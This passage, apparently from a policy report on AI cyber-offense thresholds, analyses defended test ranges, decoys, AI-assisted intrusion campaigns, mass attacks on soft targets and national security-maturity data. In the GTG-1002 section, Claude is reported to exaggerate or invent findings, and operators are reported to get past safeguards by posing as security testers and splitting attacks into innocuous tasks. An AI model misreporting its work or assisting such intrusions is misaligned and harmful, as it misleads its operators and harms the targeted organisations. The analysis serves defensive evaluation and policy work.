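The missing penalty for alerts may matter most. In the range, a model can scan every machine, guess passwords and repeat a failed exploit as often as its budget allows. On a monitored network, any of these might get it thrown out. Suppose each of the 32 steps carries a chance *d* that defenders notice the intruder and remove it in time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all of them unstopped is

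(1 − d)³²

The attacker gets through about half the time with d at 2%, 19% of the time at 5%, and 3% at 10%. A model that completes six in ten undefended attempts would complete only about one in nine if it faced a 5% risk of being caught at each step. These values of d are invented, and a model that knew it could be caught might behave more quietly. But even fairly unreliable monitoring can stop most long attacks if someone acts on the alarms.

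Stolen passwords weaken this protection by shortening the attack. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports on tests by Booz Allen, an American contractor that sells security services. The company ran models against a defended company network and scored them using traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors. Given one employee's stolen login, Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt.

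In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response, partly because undefended ranges would soon be too easy to be useful for comparing the best models. The ranges it described in July had none of these features. AISI's caution about security teams applied even to Zero Energy, the better-secured range that Astra later broke through. AISI does not yet appear to have published results from a range where defenders respond.

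Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a defended system of their own, a staging copy of the institute's cloud research platform. They found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is useful evidence that defended systems contain flaws their owners have missed. However, it was a supervised search by the owners and did not test whether anyone would have caught an intruder.

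Sperisen and colleagues, whose agents had solved every challenge from the RAND trial, also concluded that future tests should include active defenders. They observed one model saving time and money by exploiting the progress another model had already made on a system. A network that has not been fully cleaned up after an intrusion may therefore be easier to attack than it was before. Agents under test also breached a real company in July 2026, as McKerchar describes in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*.

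### Networks that fight back

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that AISI proposed, in which an AI attacker was sent into the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES, which sell security products and simulated networks, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that undefended ranges are out of date.

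The defenders tightened settings, watched for intruders and responded while the attack was under way. The researchers tried three arrangements:

- one defender on a single machine that the attacker would probably have to pass through;
- a separate defender on every machine, with no coordination between them;
- one defender with administrator control of the whole network.

Some of the tests ran for an hour each on MHBench, an open-source platform where attackers collect hidden "flags" to prove how far they got. On networks of six and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when there were no defenders and none when it faced the most effective arrangement of defenders.

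The results varied more on the more realistic exercises from CYBER RANGES. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. In a corporate scenario, it took over 11 of 13 machines when there was no defender. A defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed and cut the number of machines it took over by 45%, to about six, which would still be a serious breach for a real company.

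The researchers also tested a much smaller model as the defender. In the corporate scenario, it spotted the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 had and removed malware that Opus 4.6 had left alone. But it did not change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the systems it was defending. The attacker took 11 machines, the same number as with no defender. Similarly, an early alarm at the British Library did not prevent the theft. Describing a target only as having monitoring omits how the defender responds to an alarm, which determines whether the monitoring helps.

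These figures probably do not apply directly to organisations with human security teams. A real team has to keep the business running, so it cannot shut down systems as freely as a defender with full control of a simulated network. The defenders also repaired weaknesses and responded to the intruder in the same session, so the results do not separate the effects of hardening and response.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges like these will stay difficult as AI improves, because better models will make better defenders too. This helps with comparing attackers over many years, but it complicates a capability threshold because the target's hardness then depends on which model defends it. Two developers could test on the same network against quite different defenders, so readers can't properly compare their scores without knowing each defender's model, its permissions and how long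 it had to prepare.

### Decoys

Defenders can also plant decoys, which are fake assets that legitimate users have no reason to touch, such as a file called "passwords.txt" or a login left where an intruder will find it. Decoys may waste an attacker's time, and they may reveal the attacker early enough for somebody to respond. These two effects need separate evidence.

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises the largest test of AI attackers, a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton of Horizon3, a company that sells automated security testing. The researchers gave 21 models 174 standard questions, each containing material an attacker might gather while exploring a target, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. The material included harmless items, real weaknesses and bait. When choosing what to attack, the models took the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security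 testers in an earlier study.

When the models wrote in their reasoning that something might be a trap, they still attacked it 73% of the time. Horizon3 concludes that decoys are a very good way to detect AI attackers, even capable ones.

The models were answering questions and faced no penalty for a wrong choice, so part of the difference may be that they mark more of everything. Consistent with this, they also picked out real weaknesses more often than the humans did, 78% of the time compared with 44%. An agent instructed to avoid detection might be more selective.

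Horizon3 also says that greater ability doesn't make models resistant to traps, but its figures suggest this may be changing. Claude Opus 4.6 fell for 92% of the bait, Opus 4.7 for 77% and Opus 4.8 for 73%. GPT-5.4 fell for 82% and GPT-5.5 for 72%. These rates are all still far above the human figure, and five models are too few to establish a trend. In The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, concedes that a capable attacker may recognise deception, but claims that good decoys with a quick response can make AI attackers "completely obsolete". *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind attacks, also notes that attacking agents can recognise and avoid decoy systems.

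The evidence conflicts on whether decoys waste an attacker's time. *Hacking the Hackers* found that bait drew human testers away from real weaknesses but had no statistically clear effect on AI, because a model could attack both. *Perry* (2025) describes an older experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attacked a network and spent about 90% of its commands on decoys. It stole data in two of ten attempts without decoys and in none of ten against each of three decoy strategies. Two successes are too few to prove that the decoys prevented theft, but the decoys clearly wasted the model's commands. The difference in methods probably explains much of the disagreement. A model loses nothing by marking an extra line in a questionnaire, while an agent in a live network uses up time and tokens on every false lead.

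Unlike the other studies, *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separates decoys from ordinary hardening in a small experiment. The target was a mock records service with one deliberate weakness, a page that leaked a working access key. A small AI model attacked it 20 times under each of three conditions.

| Condition | What the model found on the page | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
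| Undefended | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | Nothing, because the page was gone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened with a decoy | A fake key that raised an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The effect of hardening is far too large to be luck. If hardening had made no difference, the probability that all 20 matched pairs of attempts would favour the same service, whether hardened or undefended, would be 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about two in a million. Ghifiardi concludes that hardening prevented the thefts and that the decoy added only detection. However, the experiment could hardly have shown the decoy preventing thefts, because closing the single weakness had already reduced them to zero. In a larger network, where some weaknesses always remain, detecting an intruder and cutting them off early could well prevent a theft through one of the others.

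The decoy's position also mattered. The decoy in the later experiment worked because it was placed where the attacker was going to look. In an earlier trial, the decoys were elsewhere on the service and the real leak was still open. A somewhat larger model ignored all the decoys and stole the records in six requests. That trial ran only one session for each type of decoy, so it shows that an attacker can ignore decoys but not how often this happens.

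Software can respond quickly once a decoy has raised the alarm. In a further test on a cloud server, Ghifiardi linked a decoy login to the access controls. The service refused the intruder's next attempt to copy records within about 0.3 seconds, even though the intruder held a valid key. All 100 of a legitimate user's requests went through. But in another trial, a legitimate AI agent working on the service found the fake key, used it instead of the real one it had been given, and was cut off. A company that uses its own AI agents cannot assume that whoever touches a decoy is an intruder, so an automatic response should be easy to reverse.

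Decoys and monitoring are most useful if attackers have to spend time inside a network before they reach what they want. Ensign InfoSecurity, another company that sells security services, tested ten frontier models and published the results in August. According to The Straits Times, all ten broke into the test system, which Ensign called a "trivial task", but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. This is only a rough indication without details of the number of attempts or the defences in place, but it fits the early results on The Last Ones, where models got well into the network and then stalled. Each extra hour they spend there gives a defender another chance to notice them.

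## The 2026 FortiGate campaign and mass attacks on soft targets

An attacker who struggles inside well-run networks can look for badly run ones instead. In early 2026 an attacker did this on a large scale with the help of commercial AI services. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. A FortiGate is a firewall, a device at the edge of an organisation's network that decides which traffic may pass.

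AWS believes the attacker was a Russian-speaking person or small group with low to medium skill, probably motivated by money. AWS had unusually good evidence because the attacker had left attack plans, victims' details and source code unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. The case may not be typical, because a more careful attacker using the same AI services would have left less for AWS to find.

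### How the attacker got in

AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited any flaw in the firewalls. Administrators manage a FortiGate through a login page, which should be reachable only from inside the network or from a few known addresses, but some organisations had left it open to the whole internet. The attacker's tools searched for these pages and tried commonly reused passwords. A correct guess was enough to log in if the account had no multi-factor authentication. Installing the latest patches would not have kept this attacker out, because the weakness was in how the organisations had set up the product.

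A firewall is also a useful target because its configuration file contains a map of the network behind it, administrators' logins, and the passwords of staff who connect from home, in a form the attacker could recover. The attacker could use these to enter the internal network posing as an employee. At several organisations, the attacker took over Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions, and copied complete databases of login details. In at least one case, the password for the most powerful administrator account was either weak or the same as one stored on the firewall.

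The attacker also targeted backup servers. AWS regards this as possible preparation for ransomware, since a victim without backups has little choice but to pay, but it does not report that the attacker deployed any ransomware.

The figure of 600 counts devices, and some organisations had several. Some groups of devices appeared to belong to companies that run networks for other firms, where one weak password might expose several customers. The total averages about 15 devices a day. AWS does not give the number of firewalls the attacker tried, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

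### What AI added, and where it stopped helping

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote most of the tools and attack plans. The plans included step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected chances of success. The attacker used a second service for help moving through a particular network. Once, the attacker gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's live network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach the machines they could not get into.

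AWS found scripts for reading the stolen configurations, connecting to victims' networks and sorting the results. AWS would normally have attributed this many tools to a well-funded development team. But the scripts were mediocre and broke in unusual conditions.

None of the techniques was new, and trying common passwords on exposed login pages does not require AI. AWS's view that the operation would once have needed a larger and more skilled team is an expert judgement about uplift rather than a measurement, because AWS had no record of what the same attacker could do without AI. The judgement is plausible, especially for the work after the first login, because every network is different and an unskilled attacker would previously have had to write or adapt the tools for each.

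According to their own notes, the attacker tried several known vulnerabilities against better-defended targets and failed repeatedly, because the victim had patched the software, closed the necessary port or was running a version that the flaw did not affect. At one organisation they had already broken into, they concluded that the main systems were "well-protected" and had "no vulnerable exploitation vectors". They could not compile exploits, fix failed ones or improvise when the standard approach did not work, and the AI services did not make up for this.

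Each time, the attacker moved on to an easier target. AWS concludes that the attacker's advantage came from speed and scale, not greater technical skill. The RAND trial also found that AI helped novices much more on easy targets than on hard ones, but the FortiGate evidence comes from real victims. An attacker might move on because the target is too hard, or because hundreds of other firewalls are still open and persisting is a waste of time. The notes support the first explanation for the specific exploits that failed, but they do not show what a patient attacker could have achieved with the same AI services.

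### GTG-1002

Two months before the FortiGate campaign began, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a very different use of AI. A group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

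The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and assigned them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Humans approved the main steps, such as starting to exploit a flaw, using stolen passwords or the final choice of which data to take.

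| | FortiGate campaign | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One person or a small group of limited skill | A well-resourced, state-sponsored group |
| Choice of targets | Any organisation with an exposed login page and a weak password | About 30 chosen organisations |
| AI's role | Planning, writing tools, advice | Most of the attack itself |
| Known result | More than 600 devices | A handful of intrusions |
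| Reported difficulties | Patched software, closed ports, well-protected systems | Claude exaggerated or invented findings |

If "a handful" means between three and six, GTG-1002 succeeded against 10 to 20% of its targets. Anthropic doesn't describe the victims' security, so it is unclear whether better defences explain the failures. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic also banned the group's accounts as it found them, over ten days, which may have cut some intrusions short. It can see only what people do with Claude, so it may have missed successes the group achieved by other means.

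The two cases do show that the attackers' aims determined which defences mattered. The FortiGate attacker needed victims, and any would do. GTG-1002 wanted information from particular organisations, so it could not replace a well-defended ministry with a badly defended shop.

Reports of AI misuse have since become much more common. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026* is indexed under 37 group labels like GTG-1002, but it covers misuse in general, so the labels are not a count of intrusions. The July breach of Hugging Face is one of the best documented AI intrusions since mid-2026, but it is poor evidence of how criminals choose their victims because OpenAI's agents carried it out. The FortiGate campaign is still more useful for studying attacks on soft targets because the attacker's notes are available.

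### The case for a soft-target threshold

Several developers reserve their highest cyber ratings for attacks on hardened targets. Even with AI, the FortiGate attacker could do little against such targets, and so would have fallen well short of that threshold. A threshold based on soft targets would instead measure how much a model helps people break into those.

The argument for it is simple. The total harm from a campaign is

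H = N × L

where N is the number of victims and L is the average loss of each. An attacker can cause a given amount of harm with a large L, by breaking into something very valuable, or with a large N. Very valuable systems often have good defences, so a large L usually takes skill. A large N takes mainly speed and persistence, which software can supply cheaply. If AI multiplies N by ten, harm also rises tenfold, even if the attacker never learns to beat a competent security team.

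Two earlier attacks show how much harm a large N can do, although neither fits the argument perfectly.

### WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. In May 2017 it encrypted files and demanded a ransom on more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor. BBC News' *NHS 'could have prevented' WannaCry ransomware attack* gives more than 150 countries. The National Audit Office examined the attack's effect on the health service in England.

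The victims there were soft targets. Every infected organisation was running a version of Windows that was unpatched or that Microsoft no longer supported. Most could have installed Microsoft's patch, and the health service's technology body had sent two alerts asking them to. Even without the patch, a properly managed firewall would have protected them.

The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts. It locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 shut systems down as a precaution, lost access to records they shared with an infected trust, or disconnected from the health service's network. So if N counts only the organisations that an attacker breaks into, it can miss more than half of those the attack disrupts. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere, but no organisation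 reported harm to a patient.

The National Audit Office gives no cost because the health service had not calculated one. The often-quoted estimate of £92 million comes from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018). It consists of £19 million in lost patient care and £73 million in IT support, most of it after the attack. The department calls these figures approximate because nobody had collected cost data systematically. The total averages a little over £1 million for each of the 80 trusts, a loss that a hospital can survive. Murphy and Stone put the worldwide loss at more than $4 billion.

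The harm could have been greater, but on the first evening a security researcher found and activated a "kill switch" in the worm that stopped it from locking more devices.

WannaCry supports the claim that many ordinary losses can add up to a disaster, but it gives less support to the claim about ordinary skill. The worm depended on an exploit that the US National Security Agency had kept secret until a group of hackers leaked it, and Murphy and Stone note that investigators attributed the attack to North Korea. The worm also did not need AI, because conventional software can already repeat one attack on thousands of computers with the same flaw. AI can add the ability to automate attacks on networks that differ from one another, as the FortiGate attacker tried to do.

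### MOVEit

Organisations use the program MOVEit to send and receive large files. On 27 May 2023 the criminal gang Cl0p began stealing data through a flaw unknown to MOVEit's maker, Progress Software, which released a patch four days later. In *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, the security company Emsisoft counted 2,773 affected organisations and about 95.8 million affected people as of June 2024. It multiplies the number of people by an average cost of $165 per record to get $15.8 billion, but offers this only as an illustration and warns that the count includes some people more than once.

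Organisations that used MOVEit were not soft targets at the time of the first thefts, because the attack needed a zero-day. Cl0p was also an experienced attacker. The FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023) lists earlier campaigns in which it used zero-days against other file transfer products. A threshold that covered only soft targets would have missed a model that found the MOVEit flaw, even though exploiting that flaw led to a mass attack.

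The case also makes it harder to assign each target its own hardness. If finding and preparing the exploit cost Cl0p $1 million (an invented figure), stealing data from a single organisation would have been expensive, but spread over 2,773 organisations the cost would have been about $360 each. A target that is hard to attack alone can therefore be cheap to attack along with everyone else who uses the same software. Some organisations were affected only because a supplier's subcontractor used MOVEit.

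The losses were also very uneven. Emsisoft names 18 organisations that each had more than a million people affected. These make up less than 1% of the organisations but account for about 68 million of the people affected, or 71% of the total. The average loss L is thus a poor guide to what a typical victim suffers. In a mass attack, much of the harm may come from a few large organisations that the attacker caught along with the small ones, and an attack with more victims is more likely to include large ones.

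The scale of the MOVEit attack took a long time to become clear. Insurance Journal's *MOVEit Cyber Hack Spawned Around 600 Breaches but Isn't Done Yet* (2023) reported that Emsisoft had counted 597 victims by August 2023, ten weeks after the attack began. The count later rose more than fourfold. A developer who waited for reliable damage figures before tightening safeguards would have waited about a year.

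### Many small losses compared with one large one

How does AI help with many soft targets compare with AI help against one hard target? The following calculation uses the formula from the first section, in which AI raises an attacker's skill from 2 to 4. The other assumptions are:

- a soft target (h = 0) loses $100,000 if the attacker breaks in, and a very hard one (h = 8) loses $1 billion;
- a gang attacks 100 soft targets a month without AI and 1,000 with it;
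- a gang that prefers the hard target makes one attempt a month, with or without AI.

| Expected loss per month | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft targets, if AI improves skill but the gang still attacks 100 | $8.8 million | $9.8 million | $1 million |
| Soft targets, if the gang can also attack 1,000 | $8.8 million | $98 million | $89 million |
| One attempt on the hard target | $2.5 million | $18 million | $15.5 million |

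With these numbers, help with soft targets adds almost six times as much harm as help with the hard target. Nearly all of it comes from the extra attempts.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the hard target would lose $6 billion instead of $1 billion, or if the gang could attack it six times a month, it would account for slightly more of the expected losses than the soft targets. Few organisations could lose $6 billion, but an attack on a system that many others rely on might cause that much damage.

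Expected losses also don't show how much actual losses vary. The gang that attacks 1,000 soft targets causes losses close to $98 million every month. The gang that attacks the hard target causes no loss 98% of the time and a $1 billion loss the other 2%. A government might reasonably worry more about the attack on the hard target, because a sudden billion-dollar failure can interrupt services that nobody else provides, or more about the attacks on soft targets, because small firms are less able to pay for recovery.

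### Why cheaper attacks create new victims

The calculation assumes that there are always more soft targets worth attacking. The argument by Murphy and Stone that AI makes neglected firms worth attacking supports this. They call organisations with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge organizations". An attack on one of them makes economic sense when

p × v > c + s

where p is the chance of success, v is what the attacker earns from it, c is the cost of the attack and s is the expected cost of getting caught. The notation is a simplification of their argument. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of earning $2,000 from a small firm. The expected income is $1,000, so the firm is safe if an attack takes $1,500 worth of a skilled person's time. If AI reduces the cost to $50, the firm becomes a worthwhile target.

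Murphy and Stone identify three things that used to limit the number of attacks. People had to do much of the work, few people had the necessary skill, and some who had it feared prosecution. They expect AI to weaken all three limits because it can do the work, coach beginners, and remove the habits and reused code that help investigators identify an attacker.

The GTG-1002 case gives some idea of the first effect. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the human spent five to twenty minutes. These times exclude the work of building the operators' software and perhaps some of the time spent checking for findings Claude had invented. Even so, the human labour in an attack on a single organisation can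 apparently fall to less than an hour.

The FortiGate campaign supports the second effect and is weak evidence against the third, since the attacker used AI and still left their plans on an open server. But careless attackers are the ones whose files investigators find, so we can't infer much from this one case about how well AI could hide a careful attacker.

Murphy and Stone's August 2025 argument assumed that AI would keep improving and that criminals would get access to models that would help them. Both assumptions were open to dispute at the time. Both campaigns support the second, since the attackers used commercial services. The central prediction, that attacks will spread to firms previously not worth attacking, still needs better evidence. AWS describes the FortiGate targeting as opportunistic, as the theory predicts, but does not give the targets' size or say how much the attacker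 could have earned from them.

AI also helps defenders. It could, for example, find a forgotten server like the one Equifax failed to patch. Murphy and Stone accept this but expect trailing-edge organisations to benefit late, because each has its own collection of old systems and must pay to connect new tools to them. A firm might still decide that an occasional breach costs less than good security. Murphy and Stone reply that much of the damage falls on customers, who have no say in the decision, and that a firm that waits until it is attacked may have to compete with everyone else to hire the same specialists.

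### Three objections

#### Criminals can't cash in on every break-in

After breaking into a network, a gang still has to find out what the victim can afford, negotiate a ransom, and move the money without getting caught. This work may limit the number of victims more than the hacking does.

The objection has a large effect on the calculation above. Suppose the gang does damage only when it has time to demand money, and it can handle 50 victims a month. Without AI it already breaks into 88 of its 100 soft targets, so breaking into 982 would not increase the damage. The gang would have to handle about 243 victims a month for AI help against soft targets to add as much expected harm as AI help against the hard one.

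But gangs can reduce the work. Emsisoft reports that Cl0p had increasingly stopped encrypting victims' files and instead stole data and threatened to publish it, probably so it could rob as many organisations as possible before a patch appeared. AI might also take over some of the negotiation. And an attack can do great damage without earning much. WannaCry brought in only about $250,000 in ransom, according to Murphy and Stone, so it caused roughly $16,000 of damage for every dollar the attackers received. No health service organisation in England paid, as far as the authorities knew, but hospitals still had to cancel appointments.

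A gang that wants money has little reason to repeat such an unprofitable attack. The difficulty of making money from mass attacks is therefore a good reason to lower estimates of criminal harm from them, but it offers much less protection against attackers with other motives, such as a state or a vandal who wants disruption.

#### Defenders can also act in bulk

A software maker can write one patch that protects every customer, so defence can scale just as attacks can. An American official told Insurance Journal that many organisations had installed the MOVEit patch before anyone could use the flaw against them. In England, 44% of general practices had applied the patches against WannaCry by Sunday evening, two days after the attack. Central teams and IT suppliers did much of this work, which small practices could hardly have managed alone.

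How fast attackers and defenders can act on a newly disclosed flaw is a separate problem. Even instant patching would not have stopped the FortiGate attacker from guessing passwords. The closest equivalent to a patch would be for the maker to ship firewalls that refuse logins from the open internet and require a second proof of identity. That could protect many new customers, but existing ones might still have to change their settings. WannaCry exposed a similar gap, because some hospital scanners ran an old version of Windows that only the scanners' manufacturers could update.

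Bulk defence is a strong reason not to assume that N will keep growing as fast as attackers' tools improve. It works best where many organisations share a product that someone else can fix for them, and worst where each organisation has made its own mistake.

#### Most models might already cross the threshold

This is the most serious objection for anyone who has to write a threshold. The FortiGate attacker used AI services that were commercially available in January 2026. If a model crosses the threshold whenever it helps a person of limited skill break into soft targets, those services had already crossed it, and most capable models released since would too. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 can also help with such attacks, and their developers cannot withdraw them.

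A developer could not use a threshold like this to judge whether a new model was more dangerous than the last one. Staff might also get used to seeing every model rated dangerous and stop taking the rating seriously. Strict limits at one company would achieve little on their own, because the FortiGate attacker already had a second service to turn to.

Soft targets still matter for safeguards. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 by watching how people used its model, and the same kind of monitoring makes sense for any model, new or old, that can help with ordinary attacks. Soft targets are a reasonable basis for such minimum precautions, but a model's ability to help attack them is by itself a poor basis for deciding whether to delay its release.

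A better test would measure how many different soft targets one person can successfully attack in a day with the model's help, and how much that costs. Two models might both be able to break into a network with a weak password, but if one lets a single operator break into 15 devices a day and the other 150, the difference matters a great deal. OpenAI's High threshold already refers to removing the bottlenecks that prevent attacks at scale, but it doesn't give a number. To find one, testers would need hundreds of varied, small, badly secured networks, and would have to record how much human time each attack takes. AISI's ranges can't provide this, because they test how far a model gets in one network at a time.

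## How well defended Australian and British organisations are

An attacker who will take any victim, like the one behind the FortiGate campaign, can do far more damage in a country where many organisations have neglected basic security. Australia publishes detailed figures every year on how well its federal government bodies defend themselves, and Britain surveys its businesses. These figures measure defensive maturity, so they are only indirect evidence of how hard the organisations are to attack.

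### The Essential Eight

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, recommends eight controls known as the Essential Eight. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) lists them:

- patching applications;
- patching operating systems;
- multi-factor authentication;
- restricting administrative privileges, so that few accounts can change important settings;
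- application control, which lets only approved programs run;
- restricting Microsoft Office macros, the small programs that documents can contain;
- user application hardening, which removes or limits risky features in everyday software;
- regular backups.

An organisation has a maturity level from zero to three for each control. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2025) matches each level above zero to a grade of attacker. Level One is meant to stop people who use widely available tools and attack whatever victim they can find, which describes the FortiGate attacker well. Level Two assumes attackers who spend more time on a target, steal passwords by phishing and try to get around weak multi-factor login. Level Three assumes attackers who adapt to the target and rely much less on public tools. Organisations that don't meet Level One are at Level Zero.

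The deadlines for patching applications show how the requirements build up.

| Level | Online services | Office software, browsers, email and PDF programs | Other applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48 hours if the flaw is critical or a working exploit exists, otherwise two weeks | Two weeks | No deadline |
| Two | The same | The same | One month |
| Three | The same | 48 hours if the flaw is critical or a working exploit exists, otherwise two weeks | One month |

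Online services have the shortest deadline at Level One because anyone on the internet can attack them. Level Three extends the 48-hour rule to programs that open files and web pages from outside. Organisations also need to know what to patch. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* (2025) includes a scan at least weekly for missing patches in office software and browsers, and since 2022 organisations have had to search their networks for forgotten equipment at least every two weeks. Checks like these might have found the application that Equifax missed.

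An organisation's overall level is that of its weakest control. This makes sense if an attacker needs only one way in, but it can understate how well defended an organisation is, because the controls overlap. For example, if a malicious macro tries to install a program, application control may still block it.

### Government results since 2021

Since July 2022 about 100 core government bodies have had to reach Level Two on all eight controls. ASD surveys these bodies and encourages other federal bodies and government-owned companies to take part. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2022* (2022) gives the results for the first two years, and *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2023* (2023) adds a third. A body that cannot apply a control in full may count a substitute, called a compensating control, if the substitute protects equally well.

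| Year | Level Two or higher, counting compensating controls | Level Two or higher, without them |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14% | 4% |
| 2022 | 19% | 11% |
| 2023 | 25% | 17% |
| 2024 | 15% | Not published |
| 2025 | 22% | Not published |

Since 2022, 87% to 94% of eligible bodies have answered each year, or roughly 165 to 180. The 2025 result therefore represents about 40 of 180 bodies.

The fall in 2024 followed a November 2023 revision that made Level Two harder to reach. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024) said the new rules "may account for" the fall. A year later, ASD called them the primary reason. The results for each control mostly support this.

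| Share at Level Two or higher | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Application control | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Regular backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| User application hardening | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Restricting administrative privileges | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Patching applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| Patching operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
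| Restricting Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |

The largest fall was in multi-factor authentication. The old rules did not specify which kinds of proof counted, so some bodies relied on weak ones such as security questions. The new rules required methods that resist phishing, and a body that changed nothing could lose its Level Two rating as soon as the rules took effect. A body could also lose that rating for application control, because ASD moved Microsoft's list of programs to block from Level Three to Level Two. For backups, many organisations had copied only the data they thought important, and ASD told organisations to consider how much the business depends on all its data.

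Government bodies' patching and macro settings improved, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain what got worse. Patching improved even though its deadlines had tightened. ASD's *Essential Eight Maturity Model* (2022) had allowed two weeks to patch a critical flaw in an online service unless an exploit already existed.

A change in which bodies answered cannot explain much of the fall either. About 15 more took part in 2024 than in 2023, but even if all of them had failed and nothing else had changed, the overall share would have dropped only from 25% to about 23%.

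Most of the ten-point fall probably came from the stricter rules. The exact share is uncertain because ASD has not published the 2024 answers scored under the old rules. ASD also gives no specific explanation for the falls in user application hardening and administrative privileges, and practice may have worsened in those two areas. The rise from 15% to 22% probably reflects better practice, or at least better reported practice, because the rules did not change and almost the same number of bodies answered.

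The revision complicates any capability threshold that refers to "Maturity Level Two". The threshold would have to state which edition it means, or it would move whenever ASD updated its advice. A body that kept its old login system in 2024 lost its rating, although it was no easier for a given attacker to break into than before. ASD changed the rule because more attackers had learned to defeat such systems.

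The annual series may soon become harder to follow. On 15 October 2026 ASD launched a successor, ASD Essentials, with separate chapters for office networks, cloud services and OT. ASD will keep both frameworks available during the transition. iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder* reports that organisations will describe their security area by area, and Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) says that each group of business functions and assets will have its own maturity rating. Separate ratings reflect how hardness varies within an organisation, as it did at the British Library, but they replace the single figure that allowed comparison between years.

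### British businesses and critical government systems

Britain's 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey covered 2,180 businesses and 1,081 charities, including ordinary firms as well as large institutions. Only about 40% of businesses used two-factor login. Fewer than a quarter had a formal plan for responding to an incident, compared with about three-quarters of large businesses. Small firms are less prepared than large ones and far more numerous, so an attacker looking for soft targets in Britain has many to choose from.

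The British government also backs a certificate called Cyber Essentials, which covers firewalls, secure settings, updates, user access and protection against malware. It requires organisations to fix serious flaws within 14 days, a much looser deadline than the Essential Eight's 48 hours for online services. About 3% of businesses in the survey said they followed it. The share with similar defences must be higher, because a firm can take the same precautions without paying for a certificate.

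Large public bodies have serious weaknesses too. In January 2025 the National Audit Office reported that independent checks of 58 critical government IT systems had found significant gaps, including low maturity in several basic controls. Departments were also running at least 228 outdated systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were. The 58 systems were chosen for their importance, so the checks show weaknesses in critical systems but cannot be used to estimate how well defended British organisations are in general.

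### Four ways of measuring

#### Asking the organisation

Most of these figures are self-reported by organisations. A survey is inexpensive, and it can cover every organisation and include practices that outsiders can't see. But the respondent may not know about a forgotten server, and may have a reason to say the organisation follows the rules. Both problems tend to make defences look better than they are.

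Organisations may be especially optimistic when they assess compensating controls, because each one initially decides whether its own substitute is good enough. These controls added eight percentage points to the share of organisations at Level Two in 2023.

The results also depend on what is measured. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* reports that 92% of the 100 core bodies achieved "Effective compliance" with the government's general security policy in 2024–25, and 79% achieved it for technology. In the same year, only 22% of ASD's larger group reached Level Two. The extra bodies in ASD's survey could explain only part of the difference. Even if all 40 or so bodies that reached Level Two were in the core group, only about 40% of that group would have reached it, roughly half the 79%. A body can evidently be rated "effective" on technology without reaching Level Two,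 which the policy requires.

#### Sending in an assessor

An outside assessor can examine an organisation's systems directly instead of relying on its self-assessment. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* describes an audit of the department that runs the Australian parliament's network, which has 4,817 users and 10,951 devices. The Australian National Audit Office found seven of the eight controls below the required standard. The department had relied on compensating controls that did not cover all its systems. It had backed its latest self-assessment with testing but had limited evidence for earlier ones.

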